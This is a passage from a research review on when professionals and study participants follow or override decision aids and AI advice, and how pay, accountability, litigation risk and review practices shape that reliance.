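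Anderson, Jennings and colleagues (1995), in *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures*, had American judges read about an alleged audit failure and assess the auditor's liability. The aid in the case was for analytical procedures, in which an auditor compares a company's figures with what other information suggests they should be. Auditors who used the aid only partly faced more liability than auditors who had no aid. Those who used it fully but still missed the error faced no less liability than auditors without one.

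Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) presented actual jurors with a hypothetical lawsuit and varied the aid's reliability. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible than one who had not used an aid, and held an auditor who followed it less responsible, even though its recommendation had turned out to be wrong. When the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference to their judgments.

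The table compares each auditor with one who had no aid.

| Study | Auditor followed the aid | Auditor overrode it or used it only partly |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues, judges | No less liability | More liability |
| Lowe and colleagues, jurors, reliable aid | Less responsibility | More responsibility |
| Lowe and colleagues, jurors, unreliable aid | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |

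Judges and jurors disagreed about whether following an aid counts in an auditor's favour, but both penalised auditors for departing from it, at least when it was reliable. An auditor who already has a reliable aid is therefore safer following it, whether a judge or a jury decides the case. But if a judge decides, providing an aid doesn't protect the firm, and the firm can then be faulted when an auditor departs from it.

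Greater liability for errors made by overriding an aid gives auditors a reason to follow it even where they could improve on it. Suppose there are two possible answers, and a wrong answer brings one unit of liability if the auditor followed the aid and two if the auditor overrode it. In some type of case, the aid is right only 40% of the time. Over 100 such cases, following it produces 60 errors and 60 units of liability, while overriding it produces 40 errors and 80 units of liability. The auditor therefore faces less liability by following the aid, even though overriding it would be more accurate.

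If an error costs *k* times as much after an override, overriding reduces expected liability only when the aid's chance of being right is below 1/(1 + *k*). With equal liability, the threshold is one half, which is also the point below which overriding improves accuracy. When *k* is two, the threshold falls to one third. If the aid's chance of being right is between one third and one half, following it lowers expected liability even though overriding it would be more accurate. Few cases may fall in that range if the aid is good, but an expert's judgment would be most useful in those cases.

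Rufus got a somewhat different result with 226 qualified jurors, who considered a lawsuit against a tax preparer. According to a description of Rufus in *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, following the aid lowered liability regardless of how reliable the aid was. If jurors do hold people less liable for following an unreliable aid, the auditors who adopted an unrealistic recommendation in the 2008 experiment may have judged their legal position correctly.

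Research on doctors also finds that overriding an aid can increase perceived liability. In an experiment described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality on a scan more harshly when an AI system had detected it and the radiologist had disagreed. However, according to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, telling mock jurors the system's error rates reduced the perceived liability. An error rate gives jurors a reason to believe that a careful person might reject the system's advice.

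A follow-up with 282 participants, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified*, varied how the radiologist worked. In both versions of the case, the AI system flagged a brain scan as abnormal and the radiologist wrongly concluded that there was no bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of participants found the radiologist at fault when the radiologist had reviewed the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had reviewed it twice. If the researchers divided the participants evenly between the two versions, the gap is about four standard errors and is unlikely to be due to chance.

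The override and the injury were the same in both versions, but a second look made the radiologist easier to defend. Jurors therefore don't always treat overriding an aid as negligence. They may accept it from someone who can show independent work, which a good written justification would also show.

Following a computer's advice does not always protect a professional from blame, because jurors may shift fault from the computer to its user. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 mock jurors divided the fault for an injury among the victim, the AI system, its user and the organisation that deployed it. About a third assigned some fault to the AI system. When these jurors learned that the system could not legally bear fault, they often moved its share to the victim and the user.

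Jurors' judgments of negligence also depend on how auditors use technology. Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) found that jurors saw more negligence when auditors let AI choose which unusual transactions to investigate than when the audit team chose. In *Do Audit Data Analytics Influence Juror Perceptions of Audit Quality* (Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Carlson, 2023), jurors evaluated auditors who had approved a client's internal controls, and saw more negligence when the auditors had relied on traditional sampling than when they had used advanced data analysis. These experiments compare audit methods rather than decisions to follow or override a recommendation, but they suggest that auditors cannot assume a jury will always prefer a machine's choice to a person's.

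### Do people choose whatever is easiest to defend?

People who expect to answer for a judgment may move towards the option they think they can defend most easily, which could reconcile much of this evidence. That option is often the aid's recommendation in a courtroom, but it may be their own reasoning in a memo about a single bond.

The lawsuit experiments fit this idea best. The practitioners in the 2008 experiment followed a recommendation they had little confidence in because they expected it to help them in court. If they had believed the aid was accurate, their confidence would have risen along with their reliance. The findings on jurors suggest that expecting help in court was reasonable for a reliable aid.

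People who must justify disagreeing with an aid tend to agree with it more. This may be because an answer that matches the aid needs no defence, but the effort of writing a justification explains the result equally well. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask people who follow the aid to write something of the same length, unrelated to their reasons. If agreement still rose, the extra writing could not be the cause.

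The results for justifying every judgment are harder to interpret. Ashton's 1990 auditors may have thought that a formula with a 50% success rate would be a poor justification. They also belonged to a profession that values independent judgment. Hayes notes that auditors' code of conduct forbids them to subordinate their judgment to others, and takes this to include the output of a decision aid. But in the 2001 experiment, the same requirement did not change agreement with the aid. Both findings fit the idea if people in the two experiments expected different reactions to their explanations, but unless researchers measure those expectations beforehand, that assumption could be used to explain either result.

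Defensibility explains almost nothing about how people respond to prizes, feedback and fixed penalties. An auditor who can win money only by being right gains nothing from a good excuse for being wrong, so defensibility can't explain why Ashton's competing auditors, or the students earning ten cents per prediction, seem to have departed from their formulas. It also can't easily explain the auditors in the 1997 experiment who shifted away from an aid that agreed with them, since they gave up the answer with the most support. Overconfidence, misdirected effort and arousal remain better explanations for those results.

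People may also rely on an aid, or ignore it, for more ordinary reasons. In Hayes's own experiment, 132 senior auditors assessed fraud risk and could choose whether to use an aid. Their reliance depended more on how useful they thought the aid was than on factors from earlier research, such as confidence. The practitioners in the 2008 experiment mostly attributed low reliance in everyday work to uncertainty about aids' accuracy and a lack of refresher training, neither of which has much to do with fear of having to defend a decision.

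A direct test would give all auditors the same aid and cases but vary what they are told about their reviewer. One group would learn that the reviewer expects them to follow the firm's aid unless they have a specific reason not to, and a second would learn that the reviewer wants to see independent reasoning. A third group would face only a fixed fine for each error. Before starting, all the auditors would say which kind of answer they expected to be easier to defend. If defensibility matters, reliance on the aid should rise in the first group and fall in the second. In the third group, what auditors consider defensible should be unrelated to what they do.

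## Do incentives and accountability make people override AI advice?

Most decision aids in the older experiments were simple formulas. Recent experiments use machine-learning systems or language models, and not all of them reproduce Ashton's result. In the largest experiment, people whose pay depended on accuracy followed an algorithm more closely than people on fixed pay. In others, people followed AI advice less when they could earn a bonus for deciding independently, or when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it.

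### Paying people for accurate estimates

*Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (*Management Science*, January 2026) is the most direct modern test of the older incentive results. In it, Greiner and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Ashton and of Arkes and his co-authors.

The 1,489 participants estimated the nightly prices of ten Airbnb apartments in Vienna, using a photo, a description, review scores and a map for each. About a third worked without advice. The other 989 made a first estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then made a final estimate. The researchers had trained the algorithm on about 12,000 Vienna listings. They told roughly half of the 989 that its estimates also drew on advice from five people who knew the local property market.

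The study compared three pay schemes: fixed pay, pay based on individual performance, and a tournament. The researchers measured reliance by weight of advice, the same 0-to-1 scale used in the litigation experiment with 235 auditors.

The algorithm predicted prices far better than the participants did. In a regression of the true price on both estimates, the algorithm's estimate had a coefficient of about 0.85 and the participant's had a coefficient of about 0.05. Participants who wanted to be accurate should therefore have moved almost all the way to the algorithm's estimate.

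Incentives made people rely more on the advice. When the description did not mention human experts, performance pay raised the average weight of advice by 0.14 on the first apartment and by 0.09 on the last five. The tournament raised it by 0.05 on the first apartment, which was not significant, and by 0.07 on the last five. Performance pay made less difference when the description mentioned experts, because people on fixed pay already relied more on that advice.

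Participants with incentives also worked harder. They spent six or seven seconds longer on each apartment, with nearly all the extra time going into their first estimate, but then gave that estimate less weight. This counts against the idea that motivated people abandon an aid because they put extra effort into their own judgment.

Performance pay raised the weight of advice by 0.08 among the 641 participants the researchers classed as overconfident, and by 0.15 among the other 348. Overconfidence may have weakened the effect, but the gap between the two groups is only about 1.5 standard errors. Because reliance rose in both groups, the results also count against one possible way to reconcile them with the older experiments, which is that incentives lower reliance among overconfident people and raise it among everyone else.

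It is less clear that incentives made the final estimates more accurate. In a 2022 summary, Greiner and colleagues reported that incentives improved performance both with and without advice, but in their later analysis most of the effects on final error were not significant. They suspect that large differences between participants made the benefit hard to detect. When they simulated final estimates with some of those differences removed, performance pay usually reduced error, but the tournament mostly did not.

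Several differences could explain why incentives raised reliance here but apparently lowered it in the older experiments. Few participants probably considered themselves experts on Viennese rents, whereas auditors judge companies' finances for a living. People estimating a price can also move part of the way towards the advice, which is impossible when they are judging whether a student won honours. Finally, the algorithm's advantage was so large that participants may have noticed it.

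### Paying people to decide for themselves

In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) start from the opposite concern, that people accept AI advice even when their own judgment would be better. They argue that ordinary pay schemes encourage this because accepting advice takes no effort.

Suppose a correct answer earns γ, a wrong one costs β, and working out an answer takes effort worth λ. The AI is right with probability P(AI), and the person working alone would be right with probability P(H). Someone who knows all this does best by accepting the AI's answer whenever:

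P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing and the effort is worth 0.6 pence, the last term is 0.10. A person who would be right 75% of the time without advice should accept advice that is right only 65% of the time, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort. A bonus of λ / P(H) for correct independent answers, which is 0.8 pence in this example, can remove this distortion.

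The researchers tested such bonuses at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology with 180 online participants, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. For each image, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, rated from very low to very high, and either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. The researchers chose the images so that people and the AI did about equally well on ten, the AI did better on another ten, and people did better on the last ten.

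The baseline group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second group earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The third group also earned 3 pence, but could earn a 6 pence bonus for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low. Maximum earnings were £1.80 in all three groups.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus on low-confidence images |
|---|---|---|---|
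| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| AI's answer accepted, all images | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| AI's answer accepted, where people do better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| AI's answer accepted, where the AI does better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, where people do better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy, where the AI does better | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |

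Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answers, including on images where people did better than the AI and accepting its answer was most likely to be overreliance. On those images, the targeted bonus raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points. Overall accuracy rose with the targeted bonus and fell with the general one.

The evidence that the bonuses changed behaviour is much stronger than the evidence that they improved accuracy. Each bonus reduced acceptance by more than seven standard errors. Holstein and colleagues report the overall gain in accuracy as significant, but it was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, that is about half a standard error, which could easily be chance. Their weighted test gave a figure ten times as large, apparently because it treated the weights as extra observations. By the same calculation, the gain on images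 where people did better is about 1.4 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased the mental effort they reported. People with this bonus were right slightly more often but got fewer images right in the five minutes, about 15.4 per person, compared with 16.3 with no bonus and 17.0 with the general one. These totals are average accuracy multiplied by the number of images completed.

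Some participants also exploited the bonus by choosing to solve an image themselves and then entering the answer the AI had just given them. This pattern made up 45% of responses in the group with a bonus on every image, 32% in the group with the targeted bonus, and 17% in the baseline group. Some of these people must have reached the same answer independently, but others said they copied the AI's answer for the money.

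This helps explain why accuracy rose on images where the AI did better even though people accepted its answers much less often. If the figures for copying are shares of all images, final answers matched the AI's about 68% of the time without a bonus, 58% with the general bonus and 52% with the targeted one. Actual reliance therefore fell much less than the acceptance rate did.

### When encouraging overrides helps

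The Karlsruhe result is compatible with the older ones because overriding an aid improves accuracy only when the person is more accurate than the aid on the overridden cases. People had the advantage on a third of the Karlsruhe images, and the AI's confidence rating helped participants find them. The honours formula did not show which of its predictions were wrong, so a bonus for independent answers would probably have made the students less accurate. Ashton's auditors seem to have been in a similar position.

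The Karlsruhe model also suggests how money could harm an overconfident person who has a good aid. Suppose an AI is right 70% of the time, and a person is right 60% of the time but thinks they are right 75% of the time. With 6 pence at stake and effort worth 0.6 pence, the person accepts any advice that is right at least 65% of the time, so they follow the AI and get 70% of answers right.

If the payment rises to 15 pence, the effort term shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, so the person accepts only advice that is right at least 71% of the time. They reject the AI's answers, work harder and get 60% right. At the lower rate of pay, they were just as overconfident but accepted the AI's more accurate answers to avoid the effort.

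This could help explain why incentives had the opposite effect in the apartment experiment. Participants there had to make their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so accepting the advice saved them no work. A student with the honours formula, by contrast, could copy its answer without thinking about the case, and a payment might have made thinking seem worthwhile. A researcher could test this by varying both pay and whether participants must answer before they see the advice.

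In the model, incentives can also improve accuracy when people judge their own ability correctly. This fits the 2026 experiment on people's willingness to say "I don't know", in which incentives reduced requests for AI advice but raised accuracy.

### Being seen to rely on AI

People may also reject AI advice because they worry about how using it will look. In an online experiment, Almog (2025) found that this concern led people to disregard AI advice and perform worse, even though others' opinions of them did not affect their earnings.

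In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) then tested the effect on 450 paid remote workers in the United States, who sorted images into categories with the help of AI recommendations. They could win a contract extension based on feedback from a human resources evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on the AI, they adopted fewer of its recommendations and performed worse.

The workers had little reason to think that ignoring the AI would help them. According to *Barriers to AI Adoption*, they knew that the evaluator had been explicitly told to assess their likely accuracy on the same task with the same kind of AI help. A worker who wanted the extension should have followed good advice whether or not the evaluator could see it.

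This is the closest modern parallel to Ashton's finding that auditors relied less on the aid when they had to justify their ratings, and the cause is clearer here. A justification requirement makes people write more, think longer and expect scrutiny, and any of these could change their answers. In the field experiment, workers had the prospect of an extension whether or not their reliance was visible, so a general increase in pressure cannot easily explain the difference.

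The auditors who expected a lawsuit relied on their aids more, perhaps because they had a different audience in mind. Following an aid can help an auditor in court. But an evaluator deciding whether to keep a worker may want to know what the worker adds to the AI, and a worker who always agrees with it appears to add nothing. The experiments did not test this explanation, though it would fit the idea that people choose the answer they find easiest to defend.

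### Accountability in accounting judgments

The main accounting experiments on this question date from 2022 and 2023, before most auditors had access to capable language models. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) reviews that research and reports that people working on financial reporting tasks generally gave algorithms less weight than human advisers.

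In *Man versus Machine*, Commerford and colleagues (2022) examined how auditors used AI evidence when they assessed complex estimates in a client's accounts. Auditors gave this evidence less weight than a human specialist's, especially when the contradicting information appeared objective. In later work by the same team, auditors who had heard about a specialist's errors discounted AI evidence more heavily than human evidence. These comparisons show a preference for human advice but do not show whether greater accountability would strengthen or weaken that preference.

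Cao and colleagues (2022) come closer to that question by studying how auditors rely on data analytics, software that searches a client's records for patterns, when a regulator might inspect the audit. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite the study among those that found auditors discounted algorithms more when inspection risk was high. Cao and colleagues also looked for a remedy in auditors' mindsets, meaning whether auditors see abilities as fixed or as something people can develop.

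Inspection risk therefore seems to reduce reliance, whereas litigation risk increased it. An auditor might expect an inspector to question an unfamiliar method in more detail than a jury would. The tools also differ. Analytics software often produces evidence the auditor still has to interpret, while the older aids recommended a specific answer.

Aghazadeh and colleagues tested the effect of accountability with 410 online participants, who each received $1 regardless of their answers. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value, either to decide whether to sell it (an operating decision) or to report the figure on a loan application (a reporting decision). The researchers expected the loan application to create more accountability because a lender would review it. Participants in the loan condition felt only slightly more pressure to justify their use of the advice (3.8 versus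 3.4 on a seven-point scale).

After giving a first estimate, participants received advice from either an online valuation algorithm or a human estate agent. Some also learned that 90% of the adviser's valuations fell within $5,000 of the sale price. The researchers again measured reliance by weight of advice.

| Adviser and decision | No accuracy rate given | 90% accuracy rate given |
|---|---|---|
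| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, loan application | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, loan application | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Without an accuracy rate, accountability raised reliance on the algorithm from 0.53 to 0.72, a difference of about 2.8 standard errors. The researchers had not predicted this. They hypothesized that accountable people would dwell on the 10% of valuations that were wrong, so the accuracy rate would raise reliance on an algorithm less than reliance on a human. The averages fit that hypothesis, but the support is weaker because the accuracy rate's effect on reliance on the algorithm differed between the two decisions by only about 1.6 standard errors.

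A follow-up with 101 participants suggests why accountability might make people favour an algorithm. They valued the house for a loan application and chose either a human or an algorithm as their adviser. When told to be objective, 54% chose the algorithm, compared with 37% when told to be accurate. Participants considered humans more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error. Someone who has to satisfy a lender may therefore prefer the algorithm because it looks impartial, even if they doubt that it is more accurate.

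Caution could also explain the main result. The advice was always 6% below the participant's first estimate. A borrower who feared that a lender would object to an inflated figure had reason to lower the estimate, while a seller hoping for a good price did not. The design cannot separate this caution from trust in the algorithm. It also cannot show whether greater reliance made the estimates more accurate, because the advice was calculated from the participant's own first estimate.

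### Advice that comes with reasons

Ashton's formula gave a rating score but no reasons for it. A language model can explain its recommendation, answer questions about it and give a confidence estimate. Its accuracy may also vary a good deal from case to case. A fixed formula is also more reliable in some cases than in others, but it doesn't show the user which ones.

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) comes closest to testing whether explanations change the effect of pay. In the study, 302 online participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which people are right only about 55% of the time. Each participant judged 24 reviews, first alone and then with the AI's advice. One group received the advice without explanation, a second also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, and a third also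 read an explanation written by ChatGPT.

Each participant worked under three pay conditions. In the first, a correct answer earned 50 cents. The second added an 80-cent penalty for each wrong answer, and the third paid the 50 cents only for correct answers given within 30 seconds.

The researchers measured how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice. The penalty had a different effect in each group:

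| Explanation | Switching to correct advice under the penalty | Resisting wrong advice under the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Fell by 6% |
| Highlighted words | Rose | No change |
| Written by ChatGPT | Fell by 5% | Fell by 8% |

The written explanations improved both kinds of decision when there was no penalty, but the penalty largely cancelled that benefit. Under the penalty, participants spent 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Haduong and Smith suspect that the penalty made people more sceptical of explanations that sounded generic. Scepticism could explain why they rejected more correct advice, but not why they also accepted more wrong advice.

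The time limit hurt decisions more. Participants with written explanations became significantly worse at both accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Some said they had simply gone along with the AI, but that alone should have led them to accept more correct advice too. They seem to have become worse at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

These results are weak evidence about whether pressure makes people abandon a reliable aid. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so always following it would have been no more accurate than tossing a coin. Participants also had a guaranteed minimum wage, which may have made the penalty less threatening. Every condition paid for correct answers, so the experiment compared different kinds of incentive but had no condition without one.

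Written reasons can also make bad advice more persuasive. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When an AI gave only its answer, tutors followed wrong suggestions 66% of the time and members of the public 76%. Adding written reasoning significantly increased this overreliance, while highlighting relevant passages did not. The experiment did not vary pay, so it cannot show whether people with more at stake would have examined the reasoning more carefully.

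An AI's stated confidence could help users decide which recommendations to override, if that confidence is accurate. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. On some puzzles the AI's confidence was high when its answer was right and low when it was wrong, and on others the researchers reversed this. Advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the confidence was accurate, but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

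Misleading confidence caused both underreliance and overreliance, since people rejected correct answers shown with low confidence and accepted wrong ones shown with high confidence. Every participant saw the same puzzles with the same advice, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the gap, but it is large. Pay and accountability did not vary in this experiment. Pay did vary in the Karlsruhe experiment, but every group saw the AI's confidence, so neither experiment can show whether a bonus would still reduce reliance, or still do so in the right cases, if users could not see it.

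The ability to question an AI system is the least studied of these differences. The explanations in the hotel review experiment were fixed text, so participants could not ask the AI to justify its answer or consider a fact it had missed. An auditor who could question the system might discover that it had overlooked the bankruptcy of a client's customer, which would be a good reason to override it. The auditor could also drop a sound objection after reading a fluent defence of a wrong answer. No experiment appears to have varied both the opportunity to question the AI and the user's pay or accountability, so it is not known which outcome would become more common under pressure.

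## How should an organisation reward and review people who use an accurate AI tool?

Professionals often know things about a case that a tool leaves out, so their overrides could be better than those made in laboratory studies. Records from firms, courts and clinics suggest that some are. In most of these settings, though, overriding made average results worse or no better, and an organisation can't tell good overrides from bad ones by counting them.

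### What happens when professionals override tools at work

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service workers. According to an earlier version of the paper, workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. Managers could still hire against the test's recommendation, and those who frequently did so had hires who left sooner than those of managers with similar applicants who did so less. Length of stay is a narrow measure, however, because a manager who overruled the test to get a more productive worker would get no credit for it.

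Bail decisions provide more detailed evidence. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in one American city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release.

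Judges may override the algorithm because they prefer to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. The judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

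The skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their better results seem to come from how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Loan officers at a Chinese lender had a more mixed record. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed about 18,500 small business loans from 2024. The officers had approved 61% of these even though the AI recommended refusal. The officers' terms earned more than the AI's would have on 52% of loans, but on average they earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent, because a few loans did very badly. These figures cover only approved loans and assume that the lender would have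 used the AI's terms even where the AI recommended refusal, so they don't measure what the lender would have gained or lost by refusing those loans.

Two studies found no harm from human discretion. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reports the first randomised field trial of a risk tool for judges, with a sample of 1,891. Judges with the tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges without it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study at a large European savings bank, found that giving a human banker the final say over AI investment advice did not make the advice worse.

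Clinicians also often override AI tools. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, a test on stored images, clinicians initially disagreed with the AI in 499 of 1,300 assessments. In 104 of these they kept a diagnosis that differed from the AI's, and they were right in only 33 of the 104. Professors were right in 11 of their 26 rejections, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. Experience seems to have helped, but every group was wrong in more than half of its rejections.

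Breast cancer screening shows why counting right and wrong answers may not be enough to review people who use an AI tool. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women in Germany whose scans were read by at least one radiologist using an AI system. The system displayed an alert when a radiologist found nothing suspicious in a scan that the AI had classified as suspicious. Radiologists rejected 52% of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and the 1,077 they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

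In the other direction, radiologists sent 8,032 scans that the AI had tagged as normal for further review. They recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Some of these decisions to send scans for review were not overrides, because often only one of the two radiologists was using the AI. Almost all the decisions were wrong if one only counts errors, but missing a cancer is far worse than recalling a healthy woman. Eisemann and colleagues estimate that treating every normal tag as final would have kept cancer detection 16.7% above the rate without AI, compared with the 17.6% they observed. It would also have cut recalls by 15% instead of 2.5%. Whether finding the extra cancers justifies the extra recalls depends on how a screening programme weighs the two.

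### What 100 overrides can cost or gain

Suppose staff handle 1,000 cases with two possible answers each. Their tool is right in 90% of cases, and they override it in 100.

| | Overrides right 30% of the time | Overrides right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Correct among 900 accepted cases | 830 | 870 |
| Correct among 100 overridden cases | 30 | 70 |
| Total correct | 860 | 940 |
| Compared with always following the tool | −40 | +40 |

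The staff whose overrides are right 30% of the time have some skill at finding the tool's errors, since overrides chosen at random would be right only 10% of the time. They still make results worse, but they may feel successful because they can point to 30 cases in which they caught a mistake.

Both groups agree with the tool in 900 cases, so their agreement rates are the same. To tell the groups apart, the organisation must record the tool's recommendation, the final answer and the true outcome for each overridden case. If *r* of a group's 100 overrides are right, the group gets 800 + 2*r* cases right, which exceeds the tool's 900 only when *r* is above 50. The organisation should also record which version of the tool made the recommendation and, where practical, what the person would have answered without it.

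A hundred overrides across the whole staff are enough to tell whether the staff's overrides are right 30% or 70% of the time, but not to tell how often each person's are right. If ten people make ten overrides each, someone whose overrides are right 70% of the time on average still has a 15% chance of getting five or fewer right. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases and 110 overrides per judge, and their estimates were still too imprecise to show how well each judge performed.

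They had difficulty partly because an override can remove the evidence needed to assess it. If a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have reoffended. The same happens when a bank refuses a loan. Suppose 60 of the 100 overrides are refusals of this kind, and 20 of the other 40 turn out to be right. Between 20 and 80 overrides could then be correct, so the total could be from 840 to 960.

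Angelova and colleagues dealt with this problem using the roughly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom released far more people than others. Without that information, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. An organisation could also assign cases to staff at random. Where errors do little harm, it could also follow the tool's answer in a random sample of the cases where staff overrode it, and check the outcomes.

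### Showing that the tool is accurate on these cases

The example assumes that the organisation knows its tool is right 90% of the time. An organisation needs to know how accurate the tool is on its own current cases before it discourages overrides, and a supplier's figure from other clients or earlier years is not enough. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence on criminal risk tools is too weak to show how the tools would perform outside the settings of the original studies. In the court that ran the randomised trial, the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working without it, so pushing those judges to follow the tool could have made their decisions worse.

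Accuracy is especially hard to establish when the outcome is rare. If one client in 100 has committed fraud, a tool that never reports fraud is right 99% of the time, so an audit firm needs to know what share of frauds the tool catches and how many honest clients it flags. Estimating a 90% detection rate to within about ten percentage points requires roughly 35 known frauds, or 3,500 audits at one fraud per 100. Undiscovered frauds are also recorded as honest accounts, which makes a tool that misses them look better than it is.

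Many high-stakes decisions will never produce enough cases for such a check. An organisation can pool data with other organisations, or have a panel of experts assess old cases without seeing the tool's answer, but neither fully replaces outcomes from its own recent cases. Until it has better evidence, it has little basis for rewarding agreement with the tool.

### Pay

Some of the recommendations below are "tested", meaning that researchers compared the options among people who had a decision aid. The rest are "inferred" from arithmetic or from evidence about a related question.

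If an organisation pays a bonus, it should reward accurate final answers, whether or not they match the tool's, and count costly errors more heavily. Experiments on paying for accuracy have produced conflicting results. Such pay increased reliance on a good algorithm in Greiner's apartment experiment but seems to have reduced it in the honours task. The advice to count costly errors more heavily is inferred rather than directly tested. An organisation should try such a bonus with some staff before extending it to everyone.

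An organisation should not pay people for beating colleagues, although this advice is mostly inferred. A contest can make it worthwhile to depart from an accurate tool, as in the tournament example. Field data from the Chinese lender are consistent with this, since loan officers added less to profits when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. That comparison was about volume, however, and a ranking based on accuracy might do less damage.

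In July 2024 the lender began to count the default rate of an officer's past loans explicitly in performance reviews. Chen and colleagues found that personal connections and end-of-week targets then did less harm to officers' decisions, and that officers got more value from information the AI lacked. Falling behind colleagues did no less harm, and fatigue and complex applications did more. The lender made the change for everyone at once, so other events in 2024 may have contributed to these results. Still, they suggest that an organisation that holds people responsible for quality should also give them enough time per case.

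Paying people to override the tool is riskier. In the Karlsruhe experiment, bonuses for independent answers sharply reduced acceptance of the AI's advice. Such a bonus makes sense only for types of case where the organisation's own records show that people outperform the tool.

### Feedback

People should regularly see how the results of their overrides compare with what the tool would have achieved in the same cases. This feedback worked in the production planning experiment, but its benefit for professionals who use AI tools is an inference.

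Feedback on single outcomes can mislead professionals as well as students. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had heard a case in which a defendant on release before trial had been arrested for a serious violent offence. Afterwards, the less skilled judges became much more likely to detain low-risk defendants in other cases, with no detectable change in misconduct. A manager who circulates an alarming case to all staff could have a similar effect. It would be safer to look for facts the tool missed in that case, then check whether those facts predict errors in others.

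How often people should get their record depends on how many overrides they make. Someone who makes ten a year would learn little from an annual score, so the organisation could report results by team or by type of case instead. Grouping by type of case might also show where the tool is weak. This advice is inferred from the arithmetic above.

### Written reasons and what reviewers see

Asking people for reasons only when they disagree with the tool is the better-supported choice. In an experiment by Jones, Brown and Wheeler, this rule increased agreement with the decision aid, though it did not clearly improve accuracy. The advice to use it in high-stakes work is an inference.

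The form should ask which relevant fact the tool did not have. At the Chinese lender, officers added more value when their comments were longer or covered matters such as a borrower's place in a supply chain or a family member's willingness to help repay. Good officers may write better comments, so this does not show that requiring such comments would improve decisions. But the organisation can check a named fact later, and if the same kind of fact keeps appearing in successful overrides, the developers can add it to the tool.

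Reviewers should see how accurate people are, not how often they follow the tool. In Almog's field experiment, letting evaluators see how much workers relied on the AI reduced the workers' accuracy from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers had reason to worry about how their reliance would look. When Almog later had workers evaluate one another, they penalised three additional uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended only on choosing an accurate partner. A separate team could keep the full record of overrides and give managers only the results.

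Public scrutiny can make people follow a tool's recommendations more often without improving their decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed. A released defendant who commits a crime can embarrass a judge, while detaining a harmless one usually goes unnoticed. Organisations that investigate only visible failures create the same imbalance. By inference, they should also review a random sample of cases in which staff accepted the tool's answer.

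### Room to adjust

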